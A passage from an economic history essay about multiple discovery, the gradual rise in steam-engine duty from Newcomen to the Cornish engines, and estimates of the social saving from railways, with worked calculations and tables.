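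Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large multiples in Merton's list, in Simonton's, in a database of protein structures and in their own sample of 12,564 highly cited papers. They looked for papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They counted two papers as a multiple if both had displaced the same earlier paper. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reformulated Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof.

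Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable. Their results contradict the Poisson model, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because their sample contains only breakthroughs that happened. Two papers can also displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. One of their main examples is particularly weak. They say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

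### Newer estimates of how often it happens

Clancy reviews several attempts to measure how common multiples are among all discoveries, including ordinary ones. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics, and 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied protein structures, which researchers deposit in a confidential database before publication. From 1999 to 2017, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins, even though Hill and Stein counted closely related proteins as matches.

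Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the United States gave patents to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so when two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. It decided 1,329 of these from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every one was a true multiple, they affected only about 0.02% of successful applications. Howells and Katznelson also cited the rarity of interferences. But an interference requires both inventors to apply for a patent on the same thing, so the figure excludes rivals who gave up or changed direction when they heard about the other's invention.

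Clancy then asks how long we would wait for a discovery if its discoverer dropped it. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else will publish it, the probability that nobody has done so after twenty years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). On these figures, most ordinary discoveries would still be unpublished by then.

Great inventions are more important than ordinary discoveries, however, and important discoveries seem to attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that several teams had studied received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery were 10%, the probability of still having no discovery after twenty years would fall to 12%. The 10% is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement, but it shows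 how both sides could be right about different inventions. The inventions most likely to be long delayed are those whose importance nobody can see beforehand, because few people will be looking for them.

Wars and political barriers provide a more direct test because they stop people from learning what others have already discovered. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem he had been unable to solve for twenty years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Research had gone in different directions on the two sides, which we would not expect if existing knowledge determined what people discovered next. But it is unclear how many of the most important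 results either side lacked.

### How long would the delay have been?

A pair of discoveries a few months apart suggests that losing one discoverer would have caused only a short delay. But Simonton reports that about a third of Merton's multiples were separated by ten years or more, while about a fifth fell within a year of each other. The gaps also varied for Cavendish's unpublished discoveries. Charles Coulomb published the law of electric force about twelve years after Cavendish had found it. Cavendish also found the relation between voltage and current in 1781, which Georg Ohm published in 1827.

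Some inventions came long after people could have made them. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 needed no new science, and weavers had had the materials for centuries. René Laennec's first stethoscope, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheet of paper. Someone who thinks inventions are inevitable can reply that they also need demand, and that earlier weavers or doctors may have had less use for these devices. This reply is hard to refute because we have little evidence of whether people would have bought devices that did not yet exist.

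The argument that the great inventions would have come soon anyway works less well for the photocopier. Carlson made his first copy in 1938, using electrostatic effects that experimenters had begun to explore about 150 years earlier, so the necessary knowledge already existed. Demand for copying was clearly strong too, because large companies' laboratories were working on it. But they used photographic chemicals, and almost nobody tried electrostatics. According to Lemley, nobody else developed a similar technology for decades.

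The length of the delay is also separate from the size of an invention's effect. Suppose that a machine saves its users £1 million a year and that, without its inventor, somebody else would have produced it three years later. The inventor's contribution is then £3 million, but the machine still saves £1 million in every year of use. Multiple discovery lowers our estimate of the inventor's contribution but not of the machine's annual savings. Watt's condenser, for example, would have saved just as much coal if five other people had been about to invent it.

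An invention that adds little to what people already know can still make a large difference. Lemley called the Wrights' method of control "a particular improvement to flying machines, albeit a critical one". Howells and Katznelson replied that the improvement was the ability to fly. Both descriptions are fair, since the Wrights changed only part of a design that others had developed over a century, but that change turned an uncontrollable glider into an aeroplane.

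## How much of an invention's gain comes after its introduction?

Most inventions, like the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, are crude at first. The steam pumping engine is a good case for measuring how much of an invention's eventual benefit comes from later improvement, because British engineers recorded its fuel consumption for more than a century. They used a measure called duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raised one foot by burning one bushel of coal. An engine with a duty of 5 million could raise 50,000 pounds of water a hundred feet on one bushel.

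### From Newcomen's engine to the Cornish engine

Newcomen's engine of 1712 wasted most of its heat by cooling its cylinder at every stroke. The waste mattered little at coal mines, which burned fragments too small to sell. *Thermodynamic Modeling of 18th Century Steam Engines* (Carr and Cowart, 2012) reports that more than 1,400 Newcomen engines were built in the eighteenth century.

The engineer John Smeaton kept the design but improved its proportions. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how he built a small model and varied one part at a time. His full-size engine of 1772 had a duty of 9.45 million, almost twice that of earlier engines.

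Watt's separate condenser roughly doubled the duty again. Smeaton tested two of Watt's engines in about 1778 and got around 18 million from each, according to William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844). Watt later reached about 26 million, partly by using steam expansively. He closed the steam valve partway through the piston's stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way.

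It saves fuel because steam that escapes at full pressure could still have done work. Suppose that pressure falls in proportion as volume grows, which is roughly true. If steam at pressure p fills a volume V before the valve closes and then expands to r times that volume, the work it does on the piston is:

$$W = pV(1 + \ln r)$$

The steam does work pV while the valve is open, and more as it expands after the valve closes. If the valve closes a quarter of the way through the stroke, the expansion ratio r is 4 and the same steam does about 2.4 times as much work as it would without expansion.

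Watt could use only a little of this gain, because his boilers supplied steam at barely more than atmospheric pressure. Steam that starts at 17 pounds per square inch and expands fourfold ends at about 4 pounds, which is hardly enough to overcome friction and the pressure left in the condenser. Steam that starts at 60 pounds still has 15 after the same expansion, so strong boilers made long expansion worthwhile.

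Richard Trevithick combined high pressure and expansion in an engine at Wheal Prosper, a Cornish mine, in 1811 or 1812. Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, puts his steam pressure at 100 pounds per square inch and quotes a letter in which he claimed a duty of 40 million. He was trying to sell engines at the time, but others soon exceeded that figure. By about 1840 the best Cornish engines had a duty of about 90 million and turned roughly 8% or 9% of the heat in the coal into useful pumping, compared with about 0.5% for Newcomen's engine.

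### Dividing up the gain

If duty began at 5 million, it rose eighteenfold in all. A rise from 5 to 10 million halves the coal needed for a job, and so does a rise from 45 to 90 million, so a fair comparison should count them equally. Logarithms do this. The share of the total gain that belongs to a step from duty d₀ to duty d₁ is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\ln(d_1/d_0)}{\ln(90/5)}$$

For Watt's first step, from 9.45 to 18 million, this is 0.644 divided by 2.890, or 22%. The last column of the table uses a different measure, the coal saved on a fixed amount of pumping.

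| Step | Duty (millions) | Share of gain, log scale | Share of coal saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smeaton's redesign | 5 to 9.45 | 22% | 50% |
| Watt's first condenser engines | 9.45 to 18 | 22% | 27% |
| Watt's later improvements | 18 to 26 | 13% | 9% |
| Cornish engines | 26 to 90 | 43% | 14% |

On the log scale, the condenser accounts for less than a quarter of the gain. Smeaton contributed as much as the condenser did without using any new principle, and the Cornish engineers contributed almost twice as much.

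For a mine owner with a fixed amount of water to raise, however, the earlier improvements saved the most coal. A job that took 18 bushels with Newcomen's engine took 9.5 with Smeaton's, 5 with Watt's first engines, 3.5 with his later ones and 1 with the best Cornish engine. Later improvements saved less because there was less coal left to save. The log scale is better for comparing technical progress, and the coal column is better for comparing savings on work already done with steam. But mines got deeper and needed more pumping, so the Cornish improvements saved more coal in practice than the last column suggests.

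Both columns leave out Newcomen's own achievement, which was making an engine that worked at all. The steps also depended on one another. Cornish engines still had Watt's condenser, so we can't conclude that high-pressure steam would have raised duty as much without the condenser.

### Checking the figures

The starting figure of 5 million is an assumption. Pole reports that Smeaton surveyed fifteen engines near Newcastle in 1769 and found an average of 5.59 million and a range of 3.22 to 7.44 million. Two old engines in Cornwall reached about 7 million in 1778, perhaps because their owners had more reason to save coal. But these tests took place more than half a century after Newcomen's first engine.

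Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) says that the early engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and that small improvements by their operators reduced this to 30. With a horsepower-hour of 1.98 million foot-pounds and an 84-pound bushel, these are duties of 3.7 and 5.5 million foot-pounds per bushel. The higher duty is close to Smeaton's average. Pole, however, thought the engine had hardly improved between about 1720 and Smeaton's work.

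The starting figure matters less than one might expect. With a start of 3.7 million, Watt's first step accounts for 20% of the total gain and the Cornish phase for 39%. With a start of 7 million, the shares are 25% and 49%.

A more serious problem is that the later figures in the table are for good engines, and most mines had worse ones. In Pole's figures, seventeen of Watt's engines in Cornwall averaged 19.6 million in 1793. Five years later the average was 15.8 million, though the best engine, at Herland, reached 27 million. Watt reportedly called the Herland engine perfect and said nobody should expect further improvement. The Cornish average did not reach the Herland engine's figure until 1820, and by 1838 it was 48.7 million.

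With Cornish averages throughout (7, 19.6 and 48.7 million), Watt's engines account for 53% of the gain and the later phase for 47%. Watt's share is higher on this measure because few Cornish mines had adopted Smeaton's improvements, so Watt's engines mostly replaced the old type. The 53% also includes Watt's later refinements. Starting with an average engine and ending with the best one exaggerates both the total gain and the share that came late.

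Sources also differ on the weight of a bushel of coal. Nuvolari uses 84 pounds in *Collective Inventions*. *Engine Dues*, an account of how Watt's firm calculated its charges, uses the same figure but warns that a bushel is a measure of volume, so its weight depends on the coal. Pole gives about 94 pounds for Welsh coal and says the duty reported in his day referred to this weight. Molesworth, in *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ and Memoranda for Civil and Mechanical Engineers*, also gives 94 but adds that engineers had more recently changed to 112.

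Pole's 94 pounds is the better figure for the Cornish reports, since he was describing current practice and Cornwall burned Welsh coal. If the earlier figures all refer to 84 pounds, the Cornish duty of 90 million is equivalent to about 80 million, and the Cornish share falls only from 43% to 41%. The heavier bushel also fits Allen's estimate in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* that coal consumption eventually fell to 2 pounds per horsepower-hour. With a 94-pound bushel, that is a duty of 93 million, close to the reported 90 million.

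### Why Cornish engineers shared their designs

Pole wrote that the Cornish improvements since 1821 had come so gradually that it was difficult to say who had made them, when or how. The yearly figures for the best engine are less smooth. Its duty rose from 45.2 million in 1826 to 76.8 million in 1828, an increase of 70%, which is nearly as large as Watt's first step. Samuel Grose had begun to insulate engines against heat loss in 1826, and this probably explains much of the rise. The average engine's duty rose only from 30.5 to 37.1 million over the same two years.

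Robert Allen coined the term "collective invention" in 1983 for cases in which rival firms openly share designs and performance data while each improves a common technology. Nuvolari argues that Cornwall was such a case. The county's copper and tin mines flooded easily, and the coal for their pumping engines came by sea from South Wales. According to Pole, a large atmospheric engine burned about £3,000 worth of coal a year, so mine owners were keen to buy engines that used less.

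Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. They charged the owners a third of the value of the coal each engine saved compared with an old Newcomen engine of the same power. Pole notes that this comparison left out Smeaton's improvements, and quotes a letter in which Watt admitted to Smeaton that this was in the firm's interest. If a job took 100 bushels of coal with an old engine of 7 million duty, a Watt engine of 18 million needed 39, so the owner saved 61 and owed the price of about 20. An engine of Smeaton's type, with a duty of 10 million, would have needed 70 bushels, and measured against that the royalty would have been the price of only about 10. The owners had agreed to the terms, and paid nearly £180,000 in all.

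Watt's patent also covered so much that other engineers could hardly build a better engine without infringing it. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower patented a compound engine, which used the same steam in two cylinders in turn. When he asked Parliament to extend his patent, Boulton and Watt opposed him and Parliament refused. Other Cornish engineers built engines without permission until the courts upheld Watt's patent in 1799. Nuvolari concludes that Watt's patent seriously slowed innovation. That is plausible, but engines did not improve immediately after it expired in 1800. The mine owners stopped ordering engines from Boulton and Watt, enjoyed their savings on royalties and neglected the engines they had.

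In 1811 a group of mine managers appointed a fellow manager, Joel Lean, to inspect the engines and publish their performance every month. *Lean's Engine Reporter* listed each engine's size, load, coal consumption and duty. The managers wanted good methods to spread and engineers to compete. The reports covered 21 engines in 1812 and 61 in 1838.

Investors in Cornish mines usually held shares in several, so they gained when a neighbouring mine saved coal. Mine managers hired engineers separately for each job, and an engineer with a high published duty could expect more work. Engineers also had no theory for predicting which design would burn least coal. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, cites G. H. Palmer, who in 1838 calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, a figure the average engine in Lean's reports had already passed.

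Engineers could compare results instead of relying on theory. Lean's sons found in 1839 that duty rose with cylinder diameter up to 80 inches and then fell. Twenty years later the engineer James Sims recommended a diameter of 85 inches, with two engines for mines that needed more power.

Cornish engineers largely gave up patents after 1812. By Nuvolari's count, they held 9.4% of British steam-engine patents from 1698 to 1812 (including Arthur Woolf's from his time in London), but only 0.9% from 1813 to 1852, when their engines were the most efficient in the country. Woolf had patented his compound engine in 1804, and most mines waited until the patent expired before buying one. He did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

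### How open and how common was the sharing?

Allen's original example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. A firm that needed a new blast furnace might build it a little taller than existing ones or blow in hotter air. It then told other firms how much fuel the furnace used, and if the change had worked, the next firm to build could go further. Over the period, furnaces grew from 50 to 80 feet and the blast temperature rose from 600 to 1,400°F. The district's output rose from 275,000 tons of iron in 1854 to 2 million in 1873, or from 9% to 30% of British production. Experiments cost little because the firms needed new furnaces anyway. As in Cornwall, they hired engineers job by job, and fuel savings raised the value of local mines.

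Allen suggested that collective invention was probably the most important source of inventions in the nineteenth century. Mokyr disagreed. He found only three reasonably well-documented cases, including Cornwall and Cleveland, and thought that such arrangements needed unusual conditions and rarely lasted. The *Reporter* was published until 1904, but Cornish engines had stopped improving rapidly by about 1846.

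Nuvolari replied with more candidates, among them Dutch windmill builders, the silk makers of Lyon and the builders of steamboats for America's western rivers. Of more than 600 American steam-engine patents granted up to 1847, only about 40 went to people in the river towns. He also cites Petra Moser's research on the Great Exhibition of 1851, where patents covered at most 36% of the exhibits in any British or American industry she studied. These figures show that people invented a great deal without patents, but not necessarily because they shared what they knew. Some firms kept their methods secret, and many improvements may have been too small to be worth a patent.

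Even in Cornwall the sharing had limits. The *Reporter* omitted steam pressure and the point at which the valve closed, though both were essential to the new engines. Nuvolari thinks engineers exchanged such details in letters and on visits, which is likely but harder to document. Engineers also had a motive to cheat, since their reputations depended on the published figures. William West, one of the busiest engineers, complained that Lean's methods understated the duty of his engines. He withdrew them all in 1847, and a rival publication reported on them and others for eleven years.

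Attempts to copy the system elsewhere are evidence for Mokyr's view. Several people proposed similar reports for the textile districts, without result. An association of steam users founded in Manchester in 1855 modelled itself on the *Reporter*, but it identified firms by number unless they agreed to be named, and few joined. Textile manufacturers competed with one another and paid less for coal, so they had less to gain from improvements to a neighbour's engine.

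We also can't tell how much of the rise in duty the reports caused. They began at almost the same time as Trevithick's high-pressure engine, and Cornish engineers would surely have copied some of that engine's features without the reports. Cornish copper mining was expanding too, which gave engineers more new engines to try their ideas on. The best evidence for the reports comes from an existing engine at Stray Park mine, built by Boulton and Watt. Its duty was 16 million when Lean first inspected it in 1811, and three years later it averaged 32 million over twelve months. Much of this gain must have come from better care and operation.

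### Learning by using

The economist Nathan Rosenberg gave a general explanation of such gains in *Inside the Black Box* (1982). He distinguished learning by doing, in which a manufacturer gets better at making a product, from learning by using, in which people learn about a product by operating it. Learning by using matters most for complicated machines with long lives, because nobody can predict how the parts will behave together after years of strain. Cornish engines ran day and night, and changing one part often caused problems in another, which appeared only after months of operation.

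Rosenberg's main example was aircraft. As airlines operated a new jet engine, they learned which parts wore out and how long it could safely run between overhauls. Over about a decade, they cut its maintenance costs to roughly 30% of the initial level. Experience also led to changes in design. As engines became more powerful and engineers learned how much the airframe could carry, the Douglas company lengthened its DC-8 airliner, raising its capacity from about 120 seats to about 250. Together with other modifications, this roughly halved the energy cost per seat-mile.

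In work published in 1962, John Enos found a similar pattern in oil refining. He studied cracking, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, and compared the savings from introducing new processes with the savings from improving them later. New processes reduced costs by about 1.5% a year on average, and later improvements by about 4.5%.

In his 1965 book on Du Pont's rayon plants, Samuel Hollander separated major technical changes from minor ones, such as adjustments to existing equipment, and estimated what each had saved at individual plants. At most of the plants, minor changes accounted for more than two thirds of the cost reductions that came from new techniques.

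All this fits the steam engine well, but breakthroughs still matter because small improvements depend on them, as Mokyr argued. The minor savings at a rayon plant, for example, depended partly on earlier major changes. The share of the gain credited to small improvements also depends on which inventions the historian counts as major. If Grose's insulation counts as one, small improvements account for less of the Cornish gain.

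### Experience or investment?

It is also hard to tell learning from investment. Economists usually estimate learning by comparing productivity with cumulative output, the total number of units made so far. In a famous example, American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. The labour hours needed per ship fell by 12% to 24% each time a yard's cumulative output doubled. The design hardly changed, so many economists attributed the gain to experience.

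In a 2001 paper, Peter Thompson returned to the yards' records and found that the yards had kept investing in cranes, buildings and equipment after production began. Workers with more equipment produce more per hour even if they have learned nothing. Because investment and cumulative output rose together, a calculation that omits investment counts its effect as part of the effect of experience.

In an equation for output per hour of labour, let k be capital per worker and N cumulative output:

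$$\ln(\text{output per hour}) = a \ln k + b \ln N$$

The true effect of experience is b. If capital grows along with cumulative output, so that ln k rises by c whenever ln N rises by 1, an estimate that leaves out capital will be b + ac. With a at 0.4, c at 0.5 and b at 0.2, the estimate is 0.4, twice the true value. These numbers are hypothetical, but Thompson's correction was about as large: the estimated contribution of learning fell by roughly half once he allowed for investment. He also found that some of the apparent gain came from lower quality, because ships built faster were more likely to crack.

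Thompson's criticism concerns learning by doing, but it also applies to the Cornish engines. Duty measures only how efficiently an engine used coal, and part of the improvement came from larger boilers, bigger cylinders and insulation, all of which cost money. Doubling an engine's duty therefore did not halve the total cost of pumping. The objection applies less to the Stray Park engine, because its duty doubled without a new engine. For the county as a whole, the 43% in the table measures how much the best engines improved, and only part of that improvement came from experience.

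## How much poorer would a country have been without railways?

A mine's coal saving is the difference between the cost of the same pumping with an old engine and with a new one. Economic historians make a similar comparison to value a whole technology. They call the result the social saving, the extra resources that society would need to do the same work with the next best technology. For railways it is:

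$$\text{social saving} = (c_{\text{other}} - c_{\text{rail}}) \times Q$$

Here c_rail is the cost of moving one unit of traffic by rail, c_other is the cost by the next best means, and Q is the traffic the railways actually carried. Cost records are rare, so historians mostly use prices instead, which assumes that competition kept prices close to costs.

Suppose that railways carry 100 units of freight at a cost of 1 each, and that any other transport would cost 2. The social saving is 100. But people would send less freight at the higher price. If demand has an elasticity of minus one, a 1% rise in price cuts traffic by about 1%, and doubling the price halves it. The 50 units that people still send cost 1 more each, a loss of 50. The other 50 units were worth between 1 and 2 to their senders, who lose only the amount by which each was worth more than 1. Adding up all the losses gives:

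$$\int_1^2 \frac{100}{p}\,dp = 100 \ln 2 \approx 69$$

The social saving therefore overstates the loss, especially for inventions that cut prices sharply. Leunig (2010) calculates in *Social savings* that, with the same elasticity, the true loss is 40% of the social saving if the price would be five times as high without the invention, and 26% if it would be ten times as high.

For this reason, the American economic historian Robert Fogel, who introduced the measure in the early 1960s, treated it as an upper bound. He wanted to test the belief that railways had been essential to American growth. If the social saving was small even on the assumption that nobody would have sent less freight without railways, the real loss must have been smaller.

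### Fogel's America of canals and wagons

Fogel pointed out that wide use does not prove great value. If railways had been as convenient as canals and only slightly cheaper, shippers would have sent everything by rail, and the country would have gained little. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he calculated what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by river, lake, canal and wagon.

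The answer depends mostly on the wagons. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, lists the freight rates that Fogel used. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon. Take a farmer beside a railway who sends a ton of wheat 500 miles for $3.15. Without the railway, he might cart it 20 miles to a canal and send it 500 miles by water. The canal journey would cost only $2.45, but the 20 miles by wagon would cost $4.62. (Both totals leave out loading charges.)

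Fogel divided farm freight into two parts. The first was long-distance trade from the Midwest to the East and South. According to a review essay on the book by the economic historian Lance Davis, Fogel took four products (wheat, corn, beef and pork) and estimated how much ten western markets sent to nearly 200 areas that could not feed themselves. He then compared the cost of shipping by rail and by water on a sample of 30 routes, adding the costs of slow journeys, lost cargoes, extra handling and canals that froze in winter. The saving from railways was 0.6% of gross national product (GNP), and it would have been only 1.3% if they had carried everything free. Davis criticizes Fogel for proposing a mathematical method for finding the cheapest routes but assuming its solution instead of calculating it.

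The other part was the shorter journey from farms to local markets, where wagons mattered more. Fogel's direct estimate, which he called alpha, was 2.8% of GNP. But much of the land far from water would not have been worth farming without railways, and the benefit of a railway to farming a piece of land can't exceed the value of the crops grown there. So for his beta estimate, Fogel valued the farmland that would have gone out of use, and got 2.1%. Adding the 0.6% for long-distance trade gives the 2.7% that later economists usually quote.

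Fogel also thought that Americans without railways would have dug more canals. He planned 37 of them, totalling about 5,000 miles, after studying the terrain as a canal engineer would. Including these canals and better roads reduced his beta estimate for local trade from 2.1% to 1.0%. For all freight, including minerals and manufactures, he put the saving at no more than 4.7% of GNP. According to Leunig, he reached this total by extrapolating rather crudely from farm products.

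When Fogel denied that railways were indispensable, he meant that the American economy would have grown to roughly the same size without them, and that no single innovation was essential to its growth. Davis sums this up by saying that, without railways, the country would have reached the income per head of January 1, 1890 by March 31 of that year. That fits only the smallest of Fogel's figures. If income per head grew at 2% a year, three months of growth would make up a loss of about 0.5%, but making up a loss of 4.7% would take nearly two and a half years.

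Railways might also have stimulated growth by buying iron, coal and timber. Fogel examined this for 1843–60, the period to which Rostow dated the American take-off. Railways accounted for 17% of the change in iron output, but less than 3% of the change in manufacturing as a whole.

### Other estimates

Albert Fishlow, whose book on American railways appeared in 1965, put the saving for 1890 at about twice Fogel's figure. They agreed on the method, so the difference shows how much the estimate depends on guesses about what shipping by canal or wagon would have cost. Fishlow also found that the main lines accounted for only 8% of the saving, because many of them ran beside good waterways, while lines that replaced wagons saved far more.

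The same pattern appears in some of the estimates for other countries, which Leunig puts on a common basis by assuming that traffic would not have fallen:

| Country and year | Social saving, % of national income |
|---|---|
| United States, 1890 (Fogel, freight only) | up to 4.7 |
| England and Wales, 1865 (Hawke, freight only) | 4.1 |
| Spain, 1878 | 7.5 |
| Spain, 1912 | 11 |
| Mexico, 1910, and Brazil, 1913 | about 20 to 40 |
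| Russia, 1907 | 4.6 |
| Colombia, 1924 | 4.8 |
| China, 1933 | 0.5 |

Mexico and Brazil had few canals, and Fogel calculated that American railways would have saved more than a third of national income if wagons had been the only alternative. The link between poor water transport and large savings from railways is less clear in Russia, Colombia and China, which may have had good rivers or too few railways to make much difference. The estimates come from different researchers and cover different dates, so small gaps between them mean little.

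The benefit of railways is harder to estimate for passengers than for freight. Gary Hawke, who made the standard estimates for England and Wales, put the passenger saving in 1865 at 1.6% of national income if a first-class carriage was as comfortable as the inside of a stagecoach, but at 5.8% if it was as comfortable as a hired private carriage. He ignored the time that passengers saved, which evidence from the United States suggests was a mistake. The economic historians Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton found that most people there took the train in 1890 even though boats were cheaper, so comparing fares alone would make railways appear to have left travellers worse off.

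Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, estimated the value of the time that railways saved passengers. He argued that without railways most third-class passengers would have walked, not taken a coach. A railway official told Parliament that handloom weavers who had walked into Manchester every week now saved at least half a day by taking the train. Comparing rail with walking instead of coach travel reduced the estimated saving on fares, because walking is free, but greatly increased the saving of time. Leunig valued leisure at half the take-home wage, following modern studies of what people will pay to save time.

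By 1912 the passenger saving had grown to 14% of national income, with 10 points from time and 4 from fares. Allowing for the journeys that people would not have made on foot or by coach reduces the total to 6%. Both figures measure what the railways were worth to their passengers, not how much lower measured national income would have been without them, because much of the time saved was leisure.

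### Objections to the upper bound

Boyd and Walton thought historians should estimate how much traffic would have fallen without railways instead of assuming it would have stayed the same. In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979), Fogel agreed, and calculated that an elasticity of minus one would reduce his own agricultural figure by 28%, which strengthened his case. Peter McClelland's objections of 1968 could raise or lower the estimate. Canals carrying all the railways' traffic might have become congested and expensive, or bigger boats might have made them cheaper. Railway companies also may not have charged what their services cost, and a lower price without a lower cost only moves money from the company to its customers.

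Paul David made a more damaging objection in 1969. Some industries have increasing returns to scale, so their unit costs fall as they produce more. Cheap transport lets a factory in such an industry sell to a wider area, expand and cut its costs. The social saving leaves out this gain because it includes only the cost of transport. David suggested that the full benefit could be ten times Fogel's figure.

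David gave no examples of such industries, but Leunig suggests the Sears mail-order company, which had a 786-page catalogue in 1897 and could hardly have delivered its goods by canal. Fogel replied that increasing returns were not very large, according to *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2019). Crafts and Abay Mulatu later found that a related gain, from firms locating near one another, was small for Britain in 1911. David's argument was sound in principle, but for decades nobody had good evidence that the missing gains were large.

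In 2016 Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck tried a different method, which values railways through the price of farmland. They first measured each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with people elsewhere:

$$MA_o = \sum_{d} \tau_{od}^{-\theta} L_d$$

For county o, the formula adds up the populations L of all other counties d, giving less weight to those that are expensive to reach. The cost τ is 1 plus the freight charge as a fraction of the goods' price, and θ measures how strongly high freight costs discourage trade. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, put θ at 3.05 and the average price of goods at $38.70 a ton. With these values, a city of 100,000 people at the end of the wheat farmer's 500-mile journey counts as about 79,000 people if he ships by rail and about 60,000 if he ships by wagon and canal.

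Measuring market access has an advantage over comparing counties with and without railways, because a new line changes trade in counties it never enters, and by 1890 there were railways almost everywhere. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how land values rose with market access, then recalculated market access and land values without railways. In their model, the whole loss falls on landowners, because workers and capital can leave a county that becomes remote but land can't. The loss came to 3.2% of GNP a year, close to Fogel's 2.7%.

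Both methods assume that every worker, machine and load of materials costs exactly what it adds to the value of output. If that is wrong, both can miss the same gains, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### When firms use too few inputs

Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped this assumption. They used the American manufacturing censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880, which record revenue and spending by county and industry. On average, manufacturers spent only about 80% of their revenue on materials, wages and capital. With constant returns to scale, firms that expand until another dollar of inputs adds only a dollar to output should spend all their revenue on inputs. The gap suggests that many firms stopped expanding before that point, perhaps because they couldn't borrow enough or because they faced little competition and kept prices high.

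In a county with average spending, another $80 of inputs would produce $100 of goods. The country gains the extra $20 whenever cheaper transport leads manufacturers to produce more. This gain is not a saving on freight, and it does not go to landowners as rent.

This is why the social saving stops being an upper bound. In the earlier example, customers gave up 50 units of freight when its price doubled, and the total loss was 69. Suppose the makers of the goods shipped had earned 2 per unit above the cost of production, and that they do not cut their prices. Customers ignore these earnings when deciding whether to buy. The makers therefore lose 2 on each of the 50 units given up, or 100, which raises the total loss to 169, above the social saving of 100. Fogel was right that people who give up an activity lose less than it would cost them to continue, but others, such as the makers here,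 may lose too.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared 1,802 counties to see whether railways led manufacturers to expand. They defined a county's productivity as its manufacturing revenue minus the cost of its inputs, which differs from TFP. In counties where market access grew by one standard deviation more between 1860 and 1880 (about 24% more), this surplus grew by about 20% more. Revenue and spending on inputs rose in similar proportions, and the amount firms produced from given inputs changed little. The number of factories increased, while their size stayed about the same.

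Companies may have built railways where they expected growth, which would make the railways look more useful than they were. But Hornbeck and Rotemberg's results hardly changed when they allowed for railway building in and around each county, which leaves mainly the effect of lines further away. They also got similar, though less precise, estimates by using the fact that counties with good waterways had less to gain from railways.

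### Why population makes such a difference

County comparisons can't give a national total, since one county may grow by attracting workers from another. Hornbeck and Rotemberg therefore used a model of trade between all counties to calculate what would have happened in 1890 without railways. The results depend heavily on how many people would have lived in the United States:

| Population without railways | Loss of national productivity | Fall in workers' real wages |
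|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 66% lower | 26.7% | none |

If population stays the same without railways, people crowd into places near water. Productivity falls mainly because workers move from counties where inputs add much more than they cost to counties where they add only a little more. This 5.5% loss is additional to Fogel's 2.7% for the cost of transport, which makes the total about three times his figure. Workers lose proportionally much more, since they each have less usable land and pay more for goods.

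In the last row, people leave the country or never arrive, until those who remain earn the same real wages as they did with railways. That takes a 66% fall in population. Materials and capital decline too, and the country loses the surplus that all these inputs would have produced. Hornbeck and Rotemberg give a rough calculation. The average gap between what inputs add and what they cost is 0.132 of revenue, inputs fall by 1.11 in logarithms (about two thirds), and total sales are 1.6 times national income because firms also sell to one another:

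$$0.132 \times 1.11 \times 1.6 \approx 0.234$$

A fall of 0.234 in the logarithm is a fall of about 21%. Most of the remaining loss comes from differences between counties, as it does when population is fixed.

In the 27% case, workers' real wages are unchanged by assumption and much of the loss comes from having a smaller country, so the figure doesn't measure how much poorer the average American would have been. Fogel asked what it would cost to run the same economy without trains, so comparing 27% with his 2.7% exaggerates the disagreement. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the true loss is between the extremes. The 33% case removes immigrants and the white American-born children of immigrants, which is easier to imagine than losing two thirds of the population, but it still assumes that none of those immigrants would have come without railways.

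All these results also depend on the measured gaps, and if there were no gaps, there would be no additional loss. The censuses gave no comparable detail on spending outside manufacturing, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg assumed that farms and other businesses in each county had the same gaps as its manufacturers. If only manufacturing had gaps, the 26.7% figure would fall to 16.5%. The margin of error for the 26.7%, from about 25% to 27%, allows for chance variation in the measured gaps but not for assumptions like this one. The gaps are not unusually large, though, since American manufacturing had bigger ones in 1997. Even the lower figure is several times Fogel's, which is a good reason to stop treating the social saving as a ceiling.

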